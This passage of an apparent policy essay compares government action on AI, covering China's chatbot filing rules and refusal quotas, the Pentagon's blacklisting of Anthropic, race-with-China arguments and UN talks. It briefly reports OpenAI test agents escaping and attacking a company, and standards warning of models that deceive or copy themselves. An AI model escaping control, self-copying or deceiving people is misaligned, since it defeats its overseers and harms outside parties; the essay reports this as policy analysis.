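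Ant arranged loans through its app, but banks and other investors supplied about 98% of the money. Regulators reasonably worried that if borrowers stopped repaying, Ant would keep its fees and the banks would take the losses. On the day they summoned Ma, they published draft rules that would make an online lender put up at least 30% of any loan it made jointly with a bank, compared with the roughly 2% Ant had been supplying. AIG had likewise sold protection without keeping any capital to cover losses.

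But Chinese regulators had approved the share sale three days before Ma's speech, and Ant's business had not changed since. The speech probably determined when regulators intervened, and it may have influenced more than the timing. Ma later gave up control of Ant, and in 2023 the company paid a fine of nearly $1 billion.

### How China registers chatbots

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the Chinese internet, published draft rules for similar services in April 2023. It issued the final version with six other agencies on 10 July, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2023). The rules took effect on 15 August, eight and a half months after ChatGPT's release and two years before makers of general-purpose models had any duties under the EU's AI Act.

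The CAC softened the rules while drafting them. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, notes that it dropped a requirement that every service have a licence and an unrealistic clause about the truthfulness of model output. It kept the duty to uphold "core socialist values". Companies must also use lawful training data, protect personal information, label AI-generated material and handle complaints, according to the consultancy Asia Growth Partners.

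In China, a service must pass a security assessment before launch if it could influence public opinion or mobilise people, as most public chatbots could. The company tests its own model and sends the results to the local office of the CAC. AppInChina's *What is China's AIGC Filing?* explains that a company must complete a full "filing" if it trains or adapts a model, or runs one independently, but only a simpler "registration" if it builds a product on somebody else's filed model. For example, the maker of a chatbot files it, and a firm that uses the chatbot to run an English-teaching app registers the app.

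A 2024 technical standard lists 31 risks that the tests are meant to catch, mostly political content, discrimination, unfair business practices and violations of people's rights. A company must have at least 500 questions that its model should refuse to answer, and the model must refuse at least 95% of those it is asked. The model must also refuse no more than 5% of a separate set of questions that it should answer, so a company can't pass by building a chatbot that avoids politics altogether.

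These rules have not stopped Chinese companies from launching products. Cui (2025) reports that companies had filed 64 services by December 2023 and 302 a year later. The total was 796 at the end of February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, and 988 by the end of June, according to AppInChina. That is an increase of 48 a month over those four months, or more than two every working day. Officials working at that rate can check paperwork and try some awkward questions, but they could not give each model the weeks of expert testing that the UK institute gives a frontier model.

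Companies that skip the procedure face penalties. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) says that the CAC may take down unfiled services, and that app stores must check a service's status before listing it. Prosecutors have criminally charged the founder of the companion app Alien Chat over pornographic text that its AI wrote.

### Dangerous capabilities in Chinese law

Under the 2024 standard, companies should also watch for models that could deceive people, copy themselves or help someone make biological weapons. The standard sets no test or pass mark for these abilities, though its requirements for refusals are very precise. A model could therefore meet every numerical requirement and still be able to break into a hospital's network.

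The 2023 rules also apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China. If a Chinese company's test agents escaped, as OpenAI's did, the company would not have broken these rules, although it might have broken China's general cybersecurity law. The rules were not written to control who downloads a model abroad, and several leading Chinese developers release their models' weights for free.

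China has since begun to take a broader view of risk. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 says that the government will strengthen AI risk monitoring and safety oversight. The clause gives companies no specific duty, though DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China* suggests that it may lead to further rules. More detailed new rules deal with other problems. For instance, AI companion services with a million registered users now need a security assessment.

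Experts disagree about how seriously Chinese officials take the possibility of a catastrophe. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises a private discussion in July. Some participants thought that Chinese policymakers would act only on evidence of human-level AI. Others thought that recent American models, and the US government's reaction to them, had already begun to change Chinese policymakers' minds.

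### The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million over two years. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. But Anthropic could not see how the department used its models and had no technical means of enforcing the terms.

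That autumn the department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run autonomous weapons, and that surveillance laws were written before AI could sift through everyone's data at once. He offered to help the department switch to another supplier.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives an undisputed account of the meeting. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might spy on or sabotage the military,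 or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. The first threat implied that Claude was too dangerous to use, even though the second implied that the country could not do without it.

At 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. Anthropic could have borne the loss of the $200 million agreement, which was worth less than it earned in two days that spring. The ban on contractors was a much bigger threat, because many large American companies do some work for the military. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business.

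### Two courts disagree

Hegseth had used two laws, and Congress sends challenges under them to different courts, as the law firm Jones Walker explains. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic. She found that the government had punished the company for its opinions, given it no chance to respond beforehand and misapplied the law. The government's only justification was a four-page memo, most of which it no longer defended, and it had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model. Lin concluded that officials had acted from "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic".

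On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law, two to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, objected that the law was not aimed at "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

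Both rulings stand for now. Anthropic remains shut out of military contracts, but Lin's order blocks the government-wide ban and the ban on contractors' unrelated business with the company. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because since 2018 it has reversed three major panel rulings that favoured the executive.

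The Pentagon has a reasonable case for choosing another supplier. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that the armed forces cannot plan around a vendor that keeps control over lawful military uses of its product. Voters cannot remove Amodei as they can a president who misuses surveillance. Lin accepted that the department could buy its AI elsewhere. But Thayer's argument does not justify making a company that sells accounting software to the navy stop using Claude in its own offices.

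This was one of the most forceful actions any government has taken against a frontier AI company, and its purpose was to remove limits on how people use AI. It may also weaken voluntary commitments, because a company that limits its own products now risks losing government business. Trump made this approach general policy in June, when he signed a memorandum ordering agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly restrict the government's use of their products.

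The export directive of 12 June, which cut foreigners off from two of Anthropic's models, was closer to a safety measure. A senior official told Fox Business that Anthropic's "recklessness" in handling problems with its new model had led to the controls (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) observed that one department now considered Anthropic's AI too dangerous for the government to use, while another considered it too dangerous for foreigners.

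### Would regulation hand the lead to China?

In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to ban states from regulating AI for ten years. Supporters warned that the United States would otherwise lose the AI race to China. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1, but their argument remains the most common American objection to AI laws. Officials made a similar argument in 1998, when they warned that regulation would drive the derivatives market to London. Chinese leaders also describe AI as a competition. In 2018 Xi Jinping told officials to occupy "the high ground" in critical AI technologies.

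Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, argues that this case for deregulation depends on three assumptions, all of which he thinks are false. The first is that the lead a country gains by moving fast will last. The second is that safety rules slow companies down enough to matter. The third is that being first makes the country safer, even after counting the risks of getting there carelessly.

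**How long a lead lasts.** The UN's scientific panel estimated that the United States has about 75% of the computing power of the 500 largest AI supercomputers, while China has 15%. American export controls on advanced chips help maintain that lead. Yet the performance gap between the two countries' models has narrowed quickly. On Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two unnamed models, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. DeepSeek trained a model comparable to one of OpenAI's for about $6 million, using chips that Nvidia had weakened to comply with export controls, though the full cost of developing it was probably much higher.

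Test scores can understate the American lead over China. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the lead shrank from 17.5 points to 0.3 during 2024, but by then the best models were answering most of the questions correctly, so the test could no longer distinguish between them. Time is a better measure, and Amodei puts the lead at 6 to 12 months at most. Even a lead that short could matter, because models' hacking ability improved enormously in less than eight months of 2026.

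A lead could also grow if AI speeds up its own development. Suppose an American company is six months ahead, and AI then doubles the pace of its research while its Chinese rival continues at the old pace. A year later, the American company has done two years' work and its rival has done one, so the lead has grown to 18 months. Abiri's figures predate this kind of acceleration and cannot rule it out. But Chinese companies can also use AI to speed up their research, and they can learn from the products the leader sells.

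Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Developers often distil their own large models into cheaper ones, but American companies object when competitors distil their models in breach of their terms of use. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of this in January 2025. In February 2026 Anthropic said that DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

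Nobody has shown how much of China's progress comes from copying. DeepSeek has published efficient training methods of its own, which distillation does not explain. But if copying matters a great deal, a company gives away part of its lead every time it sells access to a new model. Rules that made companies check their customers' identities and guard their model weights would protect that lead better than deregulation, which would do nothing to stop copying.

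**How much rules slow companies down.** Abiri believes that clear rules often help companies by reducing uncertainty, and claims that environmental standards "created Tesla and BYD". That overstates the standards' role, since both carmakers also had generous subsidies. A review he cites found that environmental rules generally have only small effects on competitiveness. Chinese AI companies narrowed the gap with US companies while they had to clear their chatbots with the government, though officials had softened the rules partly to help them.

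How much a rule would slow a frontier AI company depends on what it requires. Having to report AI escapes would barely burden the company. A 30-day review before release would delay revenue, but researchers could work on the next model in the meantime. A limit on using new models for AI research would slow the company by design. Someone worried about competition from China has good reason to oppose such a limit in the US if China does not adopt one too, but much less reason to oppose incident reports.

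**Being first to develop a more capable AI model can make a country safer from hacking.** Software companies had about two months to use Mythos Preview to repair flaws before the public got a similar model. If a Chinese company had developed such a model first, American hospitals might not have had that warning. Many people also fear what an authoritarian government would do with a decisive lead in military AI.

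Being first helps much less against a pandemic or an AI system that nobody can control. A country that carelessly builds such a system may be its first victim, and OpenAI's agents attacked a company based in America. Abiri points out that rivals soon acquire the same capabilities, so a country that drops its safeguards to get ahead may gain a few months' lead and then face the same dangers without safeguards. He goes too far in claiming that racing always undermines security, but it is also an exaggeration to say that every rule that slows development helps China.

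### International talks

Countries could avoid the dilemma by agreeing on common limits, as companies could in the race models described earlier, but no such agreement is close. The UN invited all 193 member states to its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Governments ranked help with building their own AI capacity as the top priority, while most other groups ranked safety first. The United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke about economic growth and AI adoption. The dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

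Later that month, at a conference in Shanghai, 29 countries signed an agreement to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in 2025. No Western country joined, and participants in the discussion Tanner and colleagues summarise thought it was more about appearances than clear commitments. The United States has its own group, Pax Silica, which deals with chip and mineral supplies and had 24 signatories by the end of June. None of these meetings produced a binding limit on frontier AI.

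The best-known AI agreement between the US and China is still a narrow one. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping said that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Participants in July's discussion doubted that the UN could achieve much unless the two countries first cooperated on something specific, such as how to respond when someone misuses a model that anyone can download. That seems a sensible place to start, because each country would want to hear about such an incident even if it did not trust the other.

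### Will and capacity

| Government action | How quickly it came | What officials wanted |
|---|---|---|
| China halts Ant's share sale | 10 days after Ma's speech | Less risky lending, and probably obedience |
| China's generative AI rules | 8½ months after ChatGPT | Control over what chatbots write |
| US ban on Anthropic | 3 days after Hegseth's ultimatum | No limits on lawful military use |
| US export directive | 3 days after the release of Fable 5 | To keep powerful models from foreigners |

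Money and staff put these companies far ahead of their regulators, but none could use those resources to escape once a president or a ruling party had decided to act. Governments' slowness to regulate dangerous capabilities is therefore partly a choice. Officials moved fastest when a company had challenged their authority, or when they feared losing control over information or weapons.

Governments need more than the will to act. Halting one company is much quicker than writing a rule for all of them, but a hasty decision may not last. Lin struck down most of the action against Anthropic six months after Trump's order. Officials also need to know what they are looking for. Chinese censors already knew which political answers they would not accept, so they could write a test for chatbots within months. Testing whether a model can help someone build a weapon takes scientists, computing and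 access to the model, so small budgets do delay it. A determined government without that expertise may well stop the wrong model.

### The dates

China wrote its rules to address chatbots that spread content the government considers harmful, and the dates below treat that as the danger. The first companies to clear the new procedure, including Baidu, opened their chatbots to the public at the end of August 2023. That counts as the first enforcement because they needed clearance to launch. By 2024, China also had a technical standard that mentioned the risk of dangerous capabilities such as hacking, but it probably still has no binding rule that sets a specific test for them.

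| Stage | Date | Response lag |
|---|---|---|
| Danger existed: OpenAI released ChatGPT | November 2022 | – |
| An authority knew: the CAC published draft rules | April 2023 | 5 months |
| A binding rule applied: the final rules took effect | August 2023 | 9 months |
| First enforced: the first chatbots cleared the procedure | August 2023 | 9 months |
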